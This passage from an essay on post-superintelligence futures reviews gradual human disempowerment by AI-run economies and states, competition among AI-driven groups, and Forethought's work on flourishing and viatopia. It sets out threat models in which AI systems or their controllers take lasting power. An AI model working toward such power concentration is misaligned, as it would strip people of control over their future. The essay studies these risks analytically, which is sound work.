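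Keeping many different communities would also help, because one community's mistake would not affect everyone. Hanson says that breaking the world into many small insular groups could restore some of the variety it has lost, so by his account the homeschoolers are part of the remedy. But in his theory failing cultures must also disappear, and abundance would let them all survive. The only humane replacement for famine and war may be to let people leave, so that communities grow or shrink according to what their members think of them. This would work only if members, including children when they grow up, could see how others live and join them. Even then, the best communities might not grow the most, because a community can also attract people by being addictive.

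## Power and competition when human labour is not needed

People can leave a community that treats them badly only if another one will take them in. Governments and employers have often competed for people because people worked, paid taxes and fought in wars, and people could threaten to stop. If machines were more useful in all these ways, people would lose their jobs and the ability to make that threat, even if every machine did exactly what its owner intended.

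### What being needed has given people

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. In his view, governments that wanted growth had a reason to let people own property and run their own lives, because this was the best way to achieve it.

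History suggests that being needed helps people mainly when they can also refuse, by moving away, striking or rebelling. After the Black Death killed at least a third of England's people in 1348–49, labourers became scarce and their wages rose, although Parliament passed laws to hold wages down. But landlords in eastern Europe later responded to a shortage of workers by binding peasants to the land, and plantation owners in the Americas treated the people they enslaved terribly even though they needed their labour.

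States treat some people well without needing their labour. Rich countries, for example, spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. But pensioners vote, many have working children, and most workers expect to grow old. It is hard to know how well this would protect pensioners if workers had no leverage themselves.

### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose influence over its future without any AI staging a takeover. People control large institutions partly through explicit choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy. They also have implicit control because the institutions can't run without them. A ministry, for example, can't carry out a policy that all its staff refuse to work on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both kinds of control.

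Companies would replace workers wherever AI was cheaper. They would then replace managers too, because a company that waited for a person to approve each decision would lose business to one that didn't. Most people get their money from wages, so as wages fell, companies would have less reason to make what people want. They could keep selling to each other, with one AI-run company buying chips and electricity from another. People might still get richer for a while. But if a household's income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, its share of total spending would fall to a fiftieth of what it had been, and it might struggle to outbid data centre operators for land or power.

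Ideas have needed human minds to spread, which put some limit on how harmful they could be. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost disappeared. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and also read and answered each other, ideas could spread without benefiting any human. The systems best at holding people's attention might do so by exploiting human weaknesses.

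Governments tax wages, so they gain when their people are healthy, educated and employed. A state funded mainly by AI would be more like a rentier state, which gets most of its income from something like oil and depends much less on its citizens' consent. The comparison is worrying, though the evidence is mixed. The Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generously and give them little say in government, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, has remained one. This suggests that citizens should secure their political rights before the state comes to rely on income from AI.

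Rulers have also needed soldiers, who can refuse orders that obedient machines would carry out. The 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses would reinforce each other. Companies could spend their AI profits on lobbying and on media that presented their interests as everyone's. Governments could tax the companies and pay everybody an income, but this would shift the burden to politics. Citizens would then rely for their whole living on a state that no longer needed them. Duvenaud expects many people would feel forced to become full-time activists, because they could only get ahead economically by persuading the government to give them more.

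According to a summary of the interview, Duvenaud thinks there is a 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. The mechanisms make a large loss of influence plausible, but they don't justify such a high probability by themselves, because the outcome depends heavily on how people respond.

### AI systems that act for their owners

The main objection is that aligned AI could both replace people and represent them. Suppose everyone had an AI that understood their interests and was as capable as anyone else's. It could manage their savings, read every bill before parliament, and warn them if a reform would leave them powerless. Ordinary people would have better advice than billionaires have now, and would lose power only if they ignored that advice or couldn't act on it together.

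*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* grants that this would help a little, but points out that corporations and states pursue their own goals. If, for example, individuals had 60 per cent of the agency in the world, corporations 20 per cent and states 20 per cent, giving all of them equally good AI would at best leave the split unchanged. In practice, corporations and states could probably afford better systems, or more of them. A corporation's thousand AI systems would also work together towards one goal, while those of a thousand citizens might each pursue a different one.

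This reply treats companies as rivals of their owners, which is only partly right. Shareholders can sack a board, and a company with no ambitious human managers might follow its owners' wishes more closely than companies do today. But people can keep formal authority after they lose real power. British laws still need the King's assent, yet he would cause a constitutional crisis if he withheld it against his ministers' advice. Shareholders could end up in much the same position, approving whatever the AI systems recommended because they couldn't evaluate the alternatives.

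If everybody becomes more capable, collective problems could get easier or harder to solve. AI delegates might help rival countries agree on treaties, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, but the same countries would also have brilliant AI weapons designers and might distrust each other more. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI might run things much better, giving people more effective control over their lives. This is a fair point about ordinary delegation. A patient loses nothing worth keeping when she lets a good surgeon operate, but she can choose a different surgeon next time. Kulveit and his co-authors worry about people handing over decisions in a way they can't reverse.

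The essay also discusses whether people could deal with these problems as they emerge. An AI takeover or a human coup might become obvious only when it was too late to stop, and its leaders would be fighting to make it succeed. A gradual loss of influence would presumably leave more time to respond, and it might have fewer determined supporters.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism from sociology. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people interpret what is happening to them and organise, and their opponents organise in turn. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society caused by people expecting transformative AI, possibly before such AI exists.

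He is probably right that the process wouldn't be smooth. But protest works largely through leverage, and strikers can shut a factory only while it needs their labour. Opposition would therefore achieve most before machines could replace the protesters. If people waited until they had clearly lost their influence, they might have little leverage left.

### Whether competition would bring need back

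A solved world is meant to be free of practical need, but even a very rich group has to keep up with any rivals it has. Its members might not have to work, but the group might have to spend nearly all its wealth on growth and weapons, leaving little for the things people want wealth for.

Carlsmith examined this problem in *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. Competition rewards power, which isn't the same as goodness. If groups can keep improving their chances by giving up something good for more power, they might gradually lose leisure, beauty, concern for the weak and perhaps even consciousness.

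Carlsmith accepts that human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. When a mother hires a security guard to protect her children, the guard does the work, but it happens because she cares about them. Similarly, AI systems could earn money and provide defence for people who could do neither, and those people could spend the money on whatever they valued. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and problematic in many ways, but he assumes something like it works in order to examine whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

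Some competition is negative-sum, leaving everyone worse off than they could have been. Countries that fear each other build large arsenals when they would all prefer small ones. Groups racing to settle space might burn most of the resources they found, though all of them would rather go slower. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about these cases because every party wants the waste to stop, and better technology may make commitments more credible. Drexler's Paretotopia depends on a similar hope.

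### How a small difference in growth adds up

Good values could also lose without any such waste, if holding them made a group less competitive. The strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed in a 2019 essay, is roughly that holding good values wouldn't have this effect. Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian competing with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The utilitarian can copy everything the AI does to gain resources, and only needs to act differently at the end, when the AI makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes people happy.

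Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and each would grow by 2.0 per cent a year if it reinvested everything. The first group does so, while the second spends 0.1 per cent of its wealth each year on festivals and therefore grows by 1.9 per cent. If growth compounds continuously, the first group will be e^(0.001*t*) times as rich as the second after *t* years. That is only about 1.1 times as rich after a century, but about 22,000 times as rich after 10,000 years.

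The slower group could match its rival by postponing the festivals. If it reinvested everything for 10,000 years, it would have half the two groups' combined wealth instead of about one part in 22,000. It could then hold festivals 22,000 times as lavish as it could have afforded otherwise.

Postponing what a group values so that it can grow faster only works for some aims. A group that wants today's children to have happy childhoods can't provide them 10,000 years later. A group that keeps waiting may also forget why it was waiting, or come to love growth for its own sake. And if a rival never stops reinvesting, the group will start falling behind once it spends resources on what it values. It can safely do so only when there is little room left to grow, or when it can defend what it has.

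A fixed cost does far less damage than one that grows with the group's wealth. Suppose a group with 1,000 units of wealth spends 1 unit a year on keeping a fixed number of people comfortable. It too grows by 1.9 per cent at first, but its growth rate climbs back towards 2.0 per cent as it gets richer and the cost stays at 1 unit. After *t* years it has 50 + 950e^(0.02*t*) units, and its rival has 1,000e^(0.02*t*). The group therefore ends up about 5 per cent poorer than its rival, however long they compete. Looking after human beings need not be a serious disadvantage, provided that their number and demands don't keep growing with the economy.

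Neither group could grow at 2 per cent for 10,000 years. A civilisation that started with humanity's present energy use would need the Sun's entire output after about 1,500 years. If both groups had started at that level, the faster one would by then be only 4.6 times the size of the slower. Further growth would mean reaching other stars, and the speed of light limits how quickly anyone can do that. A small lead could still matter a lot. Probes travelling to the Andromeda galaxy at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 26,000 years before probes travelling at 98 per cent, and might claim the whole galaxy.

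### Rivals who only want to grow

Copying a rival's strategy doesn't help against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", which want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, whereas an AI that wants paperclips would rather save the galaxy to make paperclips. Anyone who copied the locusts would have nothing left to enjoy, and nobody could negotiate an end to the waste, because locusts have no reason to avoid it.

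People with good values could also lose in more ordinary ways. They may refuse to lie or exploit others while their rivals do both. They may have frail human bodies to protect, which an enemy can threaten. They may spend resources on preventing value drift, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want. They may also take time to consider whether a plan would cause suffering, and lose to someone who doesn't.

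Carlsmith concedes that choosing the most dangerous opponent from all possible value systems is slightly unfair, since actual competition may never produce it. That is a good reason not to assume that locusts will appear, but they could arise without anyone designing them. If groups that enjoy growth for its own sake tend to end up with more resources, competition could gradually push values in that direction.

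He also wonders whether a world of locusts would be as worthless as it sounds. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit each other. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, many of them could be conscious. The locusts might also form a varied and changing ecosystem instead of filling space with copies of one thing. Still, he thinks unlimited competition is too likely to be terrible for people to simply allow it.

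### Whether competition could produce kindness

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, he considered a future with perhaps trillions of competing AI systems, and doubted that competition would make them all identical and devoted only to gaining power. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is mostly the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

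Millidge argues that human kindness came from competition too. People who work together can beat people who fight alone, but only if they find ways to discourage cheating. They also can't calculate the consequences of every possible theft, so a simple rule against stealing helps. AI systems might develop trust, reputations and perhaps something like liberalism for similar reasons. He thinks that slack, or freedom from competitive pressure, mostly lets values drift, which is similar to Hanson's worry about culture.

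He admits that AI systems might not meet the conditions that made human cooperation valuable. A system stronger than all the others combined would have little need of allies. Systems that could read each other's minds might not need trust. Systems that could always work out the best moment to betray a partner wouldn't need a rule against betrayal, though they might calculate that the moment never comes. AI systems could also merge instead of cooperating.

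Several readers of the transcript objected that cooperation among AI systems needn't include humans. Companies keep contracts and protect their reputations, but a world containing only companies would have nobody in it to care about. People cooperate well with each other but treat many animals badly. A partner who helps only when it benefits them isn't a friend, because they will stop helping when the situation changes.

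The objection seems right. People evolved to care about each other in groups whose members depended on each other, so Millidge's history gives little reason to expect care for people whom nobody depends on. He suggests connecting human brains directly to AI systems, which might give people a part in the AI economy again. He also wants as many AI systems as possible to be at least roughly aligned, so that they would have a reason to band together against those that aren't. The second idea seems more promising, because the systems would value people without needing anything from them.

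### Whether defence would be easier in space

Competition would do much less harm if groups needed few resources to defend what they had, as might be the case between distant stars. A peaceful group could then stop racing once it had enough territory, and use the rest of its wealth as it liked. Someone responding to Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will have the advantage at about 80 per cent, and concluded that doing nothing about locusts might lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

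The 80 per cent figure is a guess about weapons that nobody has built. The most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they are too large to dodge. Some attacks might also destroy resources rather than capture them. Physicists have speculated about vacuum decay, in which a change in the basic state of space would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If anyone could trigger it deliberately, defences against invaders would not protect a star system.

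Easy defence would also not slow the race to settle new places, which favours groups that don't stop to think. It would protect a tyrant in his own star system too, so outsiders might be unable to rescue his subjects.

### The danger in the cure

If defence proves difficult, people would have to stop locusts before they became powerful. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating them and enforced limits on reproduction, space settlement and military power. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require much control over competition, at least where locusts are involved.

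The enforcers would have the kind of power that Duvenaud fears, and they could use it to lock in their own rule. Millidge observes that distrust has limited the size of empires, because a pharaoh who wanted to conquer more land had to appoint a general who might overthrow him. An AI ruler could send a copy of itself instead. Even well-meaning enforcers could keep newcomers out, as old guilds did, and prevent harmless experiments.

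People could reduce the danger by limiting the enforcers to a narrow job, such as blocking a short list of weapons and AI designs, and by letting each group keep its own territory and defences. Several groups could share the inspections and check one another. But the weapons would largely determine how much power the inspectors needed. The inspectors might only need to watch for large fleets if every star system could defend itself. If someone in a small workshop could build a device that destroyed whole star systems, though, the inspectors would need the right to enter every workshop, and the groups they inspected might be too weak to remove them.

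## How a pleasant future could still fall far short

People might manage to control competition without giving anyone too much power, and everyone might end up rich, free and happy. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that such a world could still miss out on most of the value it could have had, without its inhabitants ever noticing.

In a "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. People can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, groups bargain instead of fighting, and nature recovers. Animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most people today would probably be delighted to know their descendants will live there.

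### What counts as falling short

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this world with a best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90 per cent of its value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 per cent. Extinction counts as zero.

They define these percentages using gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as the best feasible one if getting it for certain would be worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. So if common-sense utopia is worth 10 per cent as much as the best feasible future, getting it for certain would be worse than an 11 per cent chance of the best feasible future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction.

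That sounds monstrous, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that their view isn't intuitively obvious. They add that it concerns which prospect is more valuable, not which one people should choose, since it may be very wrong to gamble with other people's lives. This distinction only partly answers the objection, because someone may think the guaranteed utopia is the better prospect as well as the more responsible choice. Moorhouse and MacAskill need an argument to change that person's mind.

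### Errors that nobody would notice

They argue from history that a prosperous society making a huge moral mistake would be nothing new. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies that accepted such things as slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Poverty didn't force these practices on anyone, so wealth alone wouldn't have ended them. Today, people keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions on farms.

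One possible mistake is to give the wrong rights to digital minds, which could greatly outnumber humans. If people could own them like other software, the minds might be much worse off than they could have been, even if they didn't suffer. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work, and switching them off might amount to killing on an enormous scale. But giving them full rights could be a mistake too. If they could vote and multiplied faster than humans, they would soon be the majority and could end up running society. On the view that distinctively human values matter, almost everything worthwhile might then be lost.

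A society could also have the wrong theory of wellbeing. Hedonists think that only the quality of people's experiences matters. Others think that wellbeing consists in getting what you want, or that knowledge and friendship are good for people in themselves. These theories mostly support the same choices today, because better health or education improves lives on all of them. They would support very different choices once people could design new minds. A civilisation might fill its planets with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but know nothing and have no friends. This future would lack nearly everything valuable if friendship and knowledge matter. But if only experience matters, a world of scholars and close families would waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. The inhabitants of either world could be content, so their contentment wouldn't show which theory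 was right.

A pleasant future could also fall short in how it allocates outer space. If the first settlers kept whatever they reached, a few people could own almost everything. If everyone alive got an equal share and could hardly trade it, much of it would go to people who had no use for it or used it to do harm. Some environmentalists would rather leave most of the cosmos untouched, while other people would consider an empty galaxy a terrible waste.

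Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no option is safe on every reasonable view, which is a good reason to doubt that abundance guarantees a near-best future. They don't say which answers are correct, though, and some of the losses exist only on particular theories. For example, a small civilisation wastes its chances if creating more happy people makes the world better, but someone who thinks morality is about helping the people who exist won't see the empty galaxies as a loss.

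### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could do so much damage because the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If there were ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a score of 0.1 on one would limit the total to 0.1, even if the other nine were perfect.

- If all ten score 0.9, the future is worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35.
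- If all ten score 0.5, it is worth 0.5^10, or about 0.001.
- If nine are perfect and one scores 0.01, it is worth 0.01, although the average score is 0.9.

A society that did very well on all ten factors could still fall short of the 50 per cent mark. It would have to score about 0.93 on each factor to reach that mark, and about 0.99 on each for a near-best future.

Individual lives can be a bit like this. Someone may have a loving family, a good job and plenty of money, but if she also has severe depression, her life may be much closer to an average one than to the best lives anyone has.

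Moorhouse and MacAskill also model the scores as random. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth only about 0.03. In this model, the future at the 99.99th percentile is worth about 0.64, and only about six futures in a thousand are at least half as good as that.

But they assume that the ten scores are multiplied together. If value were their average instead, nine perfect scores and one near zero would still give about 0.9. Multiplying makes sense for some things, such as the number of lives and how good each life is. It makes less sense for others, such as how fairly the galaxies are divided, because an unfair division seems to make a good world worse without cancelling its happiness.

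The model also treats the factors as independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make wiser decisions about space too. If the five factors always had the same score, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great, instead of 0.6 per cent. Nobody knows how many factors there are, either. Splitting the treatment of digital minds into ownership, voting and death would turn ten factors into twelve. With each factor at 0.9, their product would fall from 0.35 to 0.28 even though nothing had changed in the future being scored. The model therefore shows how a pleasant future could be worth very little, but its numbers aren't evidence that this is likely.

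### Why most moral views are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument doesn't need the product form. They call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that people would very rarely reach a mostly-great future without trying harder than they do now to bring about the best outcomes. A view is "easygoing" if a wide range of futures would count as mostly great under it. They argue that nearly every plausible view is fussy.

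Some views set no upper limit on value. The most plausible of these are linear, meaning twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. People could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

A civilisation that filled all the galaxies could still fall far short, because some ways of using resources may be far better than others. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. He was probably exaggerating, but minds very different from ours might have experiences that are better still. If so, a civilisation would have to devote most of its resources to something very close to the best use, and people might never discover what that use was.

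Other views put a ceiling on value. Whether a good civilisation could easily get near that ceiling depends on what it applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is tiny by comparison. Over such a small range, the value curve is almost a straight line, so the view behaves like a linear one.

If the ceiling applies only to humanity's contribution, it matters how the view combines good and bad. Suppose that *g* star systems full of happy lives are worth 1 − 2^(−*g*). The first is worth 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and the total never exceeds 1. Suppose also that star systems full of misery are scored by the same formula and subtracted. A civilisation with happy lives around 10^22 stars, roughly the number people could ever affect, gets almost 1 for the good. But one miserable system would cut the total to about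 0.5, and two would cut it to about 0.25. On a view like this, a future can come close to the ceiling only if it contains almost nothing bad.

The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. One miserable star system would then make no noticeable difference, so the view is easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it can still be too sensitive to small changes. If a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced a larger number of happy galaxies, the civilisation would be worth nothing, but adding a common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great.

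They are right that this is strange, but it is also strange that two bad star systems among 10^22 could destroy three-quarters of a civilisation's value, so strangeness doesn't clearly favour the fussy view. Both views are attempts to turn moral judgements into a formula that works at a scale nobody has experienced. As Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge, the argument doesn't apply to people who reject such formulas or who think that some futures can't be ranked against each other.

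Uncertainty about which view is right makes the answer even less clear. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. A simple average gives about 0.53, which barely counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it depends on the size of the universe. When astronomers discovered around the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times bigger than they had thought, someone using this method would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight, which would be absurd. But no other method has won general agreement, and different methods can recommend different choices.

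### Whether people would find the target anyway

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, examines whether people would aim at the best futures.

The future might avoid falling far short if most people with power came to understand what was good and wanted to bring it about. Nearly everyone already values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree on them may still want very different things once they have plenty of both. Similarly, two people who start from the same spot and walk in different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

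Past moral progress isn't a reliable guide to future progress. Much of it happened because people who had been wronged could protest, strike and persuade others. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds whose makers designed them never to complain.

Even people who trusted a superintelligent adviser might not want to act on its moral conclusions. For example, a man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that after a thousand years of ethical reflection he would give the money to strangers, but he will probably still buy the present.

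So far, very rich people have given away less than one might hope, even though they may run out of things to buy for themselves. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Some may be planning to give more later, but the figures are not evidence that people become altruists simply because they can afford to.

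The essay's main argument against expecting agreement concerns the nature of morality. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be so alien that people who learned them wouldn't want to follow them. If there are none, it is hard to see why everyone would reach the same conclusions on reflection. Even two people who believed that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which experiences were best and which kinds of mind produced them most efficiently. The argument seems persuasive if the target is as narrow as the earlier essay claims, but on a more easygoing view, rough agreement might be enough.

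### Trading between moral views

The essay is more hopeful about trade, which would need only a minority to care about the right things. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a few want to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. People can also create things that satisfy several views at once. For example, a hedonist and someone who prizes wisdom might agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise.

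Trade works best between people who want different things. If two groups both want every galaxy, one to fill them with bliss and the other to fill them with monuments to itself, they have little to offer each other. Wealth could make such conflicts more common, because once people have satisfied their ordinary desires, the ones that remain may be those that can never be satisfied. It might therefore be easier to strike a deal while people still want ordinary things.

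People with the correct moral view also need to have some power. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have that view. Under majority rule, most voters might ban something that a minority rightly considers extremely valuable, just as most countries now ban many recreational drugs.

Threats are a more alarming problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat billions of them unless those who do care hand over their resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Forethought notes that very little public writing exists on the subject, partly because discussing threats may encourage them.

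MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1 per cent of what it might be. The arguments about agreement and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and closer study lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. These figures are his own judgements, since nobody can measure the inputs. They are also averages, so 10 per cent could mean a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and nothing otherwise, or a certainty of getting a tenth of what was possible.

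### Survival multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses such estimates to compare two ways of improving the long-term future. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if no such loss occurs, as a share of the best feasible value. Multiplying the two gives the overall expected value of the future. The table starts from his illustrative figures of 0.8 for surviving and 0.1 for flourishing.

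| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Flourishing rises by a quarter | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Flourishing doubles | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Every surviving future is the best feasible | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |

Making survival certain would add 0.02, while doubling flourishing would add 0.08, or four times as much. Raising flourishing to its maximum would add 0.72, or 36 times as much as making survival certain.

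The result holds only if flourishing is the lower of the two numbers. If moral views were easygoing and flourishing was 0.9, certain survival would add 0.18, while perfecting every surviving future would add only 0.08. The calculation therefore depends on the argument that the target is narrow and people will probably miss it.

MacAskill also thinks that the worlds people save from catastrophe are likely to be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. Someone who prevents a catastrophe probably did so in the badly run world, where catastrophes are 19 times as likely. The future she saves is therefore worth 1.9 per cent on average, compared with an average of 10 per cent across the two worlds.

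The word "surviving" is slightly misleading here. In the supplement to MacAskill's series, a future counts as near-zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On a linear view, a common-sense utopia that could never leave the Solar System would fall well below this threshold, so it would count as a failure to survive. MacAskill supports his figure for survival with forecasts of existential risk, but the people surveyed may well not have counted small, happy, permanent civilisations as disasters.

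### What the comparison leaves out

The model assumes that the future will be good on average if humanity survives. If flourishing were −0.1, perhaps because people had spread terrible suffering across many planets, making survival certain would lower the expected value from −0.08 to −0.10. The product model can't represent such futures, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, since two of them would multiply to give a positive result.

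MacAskill says he left out negative futures to concentrate on making good ones better, and that preventing vast suffering might be the top priority on some views. He suspects it isn't, because he expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things. But he tentatively estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, so even a modest amount of suffering could change that conclusion.

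Other people care mainly that humanity survives. Some think they have special duties to people alive now, billions of whom would die if humanity went extinct. MacAskill accepts that such duties generally favour work on survival. Others want humanity to continue much as parents want their family to continue, without needing their descendants to be as numerous or successful as possible. They would think any lasting and decent civilisation achieved most of what matters. This view is easygoing in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense, and arguments about what could be done with 10^22 stars may not persuade people who hold it.

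MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to working on flourishing is that people may not be able to do much about it. The size of a problem doesn't show how much a year's work on it would achieve. Most people don't want to die, so warnings about a deadly pandemic can win their support, and one country can stockpile protective equipment without waiting for the others. But few people worry about who will own distant galaxies, and any rules would probably need international agreement. Later generations with better AI could also make much of today's work irrelevant, or regret a treaty signed too early.

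MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, conclude only that the two kinds of work are of comparable priority, which is more cautious than their estimates imply. They guess that flourishing is about 100 times larger as a problem, 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. If the last two roughly cancel, work on flourishing should be about 100 times higher priority. They seem reluctant to rely on that calculation, which is sensible because all three numbers are guesses.

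Some researchers draw some hope for work on flourishing from the fact that work on AI takeover also looked almost impossible a decade ago, before researchers clarified the problem and founded organisations to work on it. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because people working on flourishing would often have to agree first on what counts as an improvement. Safety researchers can test whether an AI model deceives its users, and nearly everyone agrees that it shouldn't.

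## What the safety field should aim at if alignment succeeds

People can agree on what to do next without agreeing on what the best future looks like. Several writers have built on this idea to propose aims for AI safety work that go beyond preventing catastrophe but don't prescribe how society should be organized. The table compares five aims, starting with only preventing catastrophe.

| Aim | What people would do | What has to be true | Main danger |
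|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent catastrophe only | Stop the worst outcomes and leave the rest to later people | Later people will be free to fix what remains | Early choices harden before anyone reviews them |
| Long reflection | Make the world safe, then debate values before doing anything irreversible | Debate makes progress, and safety doesn't need irreversible choices | Nobody knows when to stop, or who decides |
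| Viatopia | Build a society that can find its own way to a near-best future | People can recognise a good starting point without knowing the destination | Powerful people define it to suit themselves |
| Communities with rights of exit | Let groups live as they like and guarantee that anyone can leave | Somebody can enforce the right against the strongest groups | The enforcer becomes the ruler |
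| Extrapolated preferences | Have AI work out what people would want on reflection | The AI gets it right, or people can tell when it doesn't | People act on a wrong answer that they can't check |

A civilisation could combine these aims by protecting itself against catastrophe, letting many communities try different ways of life, and debating its largest decisions for a century before making them.

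### Preventing catastrophe and leaving the rest

The most modest aim, avoiding extinction and permanent tyranny, probably has the widest support, since people with very different values all want it. They agree much less about what would make a future excellent. Later generations should also know more and have better advice, which is a good reason not to decide things for them.

Preventing catastrophe can be a modest or an ambitious aim, depending on what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition covers a rich, stable society that can never correct its mistakes, so preventing catastrophe in his sense includes keeping society open to improvement. Someone who only wanted to prevent extinction and AI takeover would have much less to do, but would be trusting that nobody made anything important permanent in the meantime.

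In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill rejects utopian planning because of its record. Since Plato's *Republic*, confident thinkers have designed perfect societies that look dreadful to later readers, and he sees no reason why today's designs would do better. He has more sympathy for the usual alternative of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". But he thinks it isn't enough for the transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive at once. Governments may have to choose, for instance, between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain time for wiser decisions. A government that only ever tackled the most urgent problem might well speed up, regardless of the long-term effects.

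The case against piecemeal reform is weaker than the case against utopias, because a reformer could rank problems by how much harm they do and how hard they would be to reverse, without knowing where society should end up. But a reformer who took irreversible harm that seriously would hold a position close to MacAskill's own proposal.

### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, his term for a halfway stage at which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares this to giving a teenager an education that keeps her options open when she has little idea what she wants to do with her life.

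Forethought's essay precisely defines a viatopia as a state of society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction would just qualify, though few people would call it well placed. For people who doubt that value can be quantified this way, MacAskill suggests a state with a very high probability of a near-best future and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This version excludes the society with an even chance of extinction and seems closer to what most people would want.

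To describe what such a society would have, MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that would help a society whatever future its people were aiming for:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
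- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other wasteful competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

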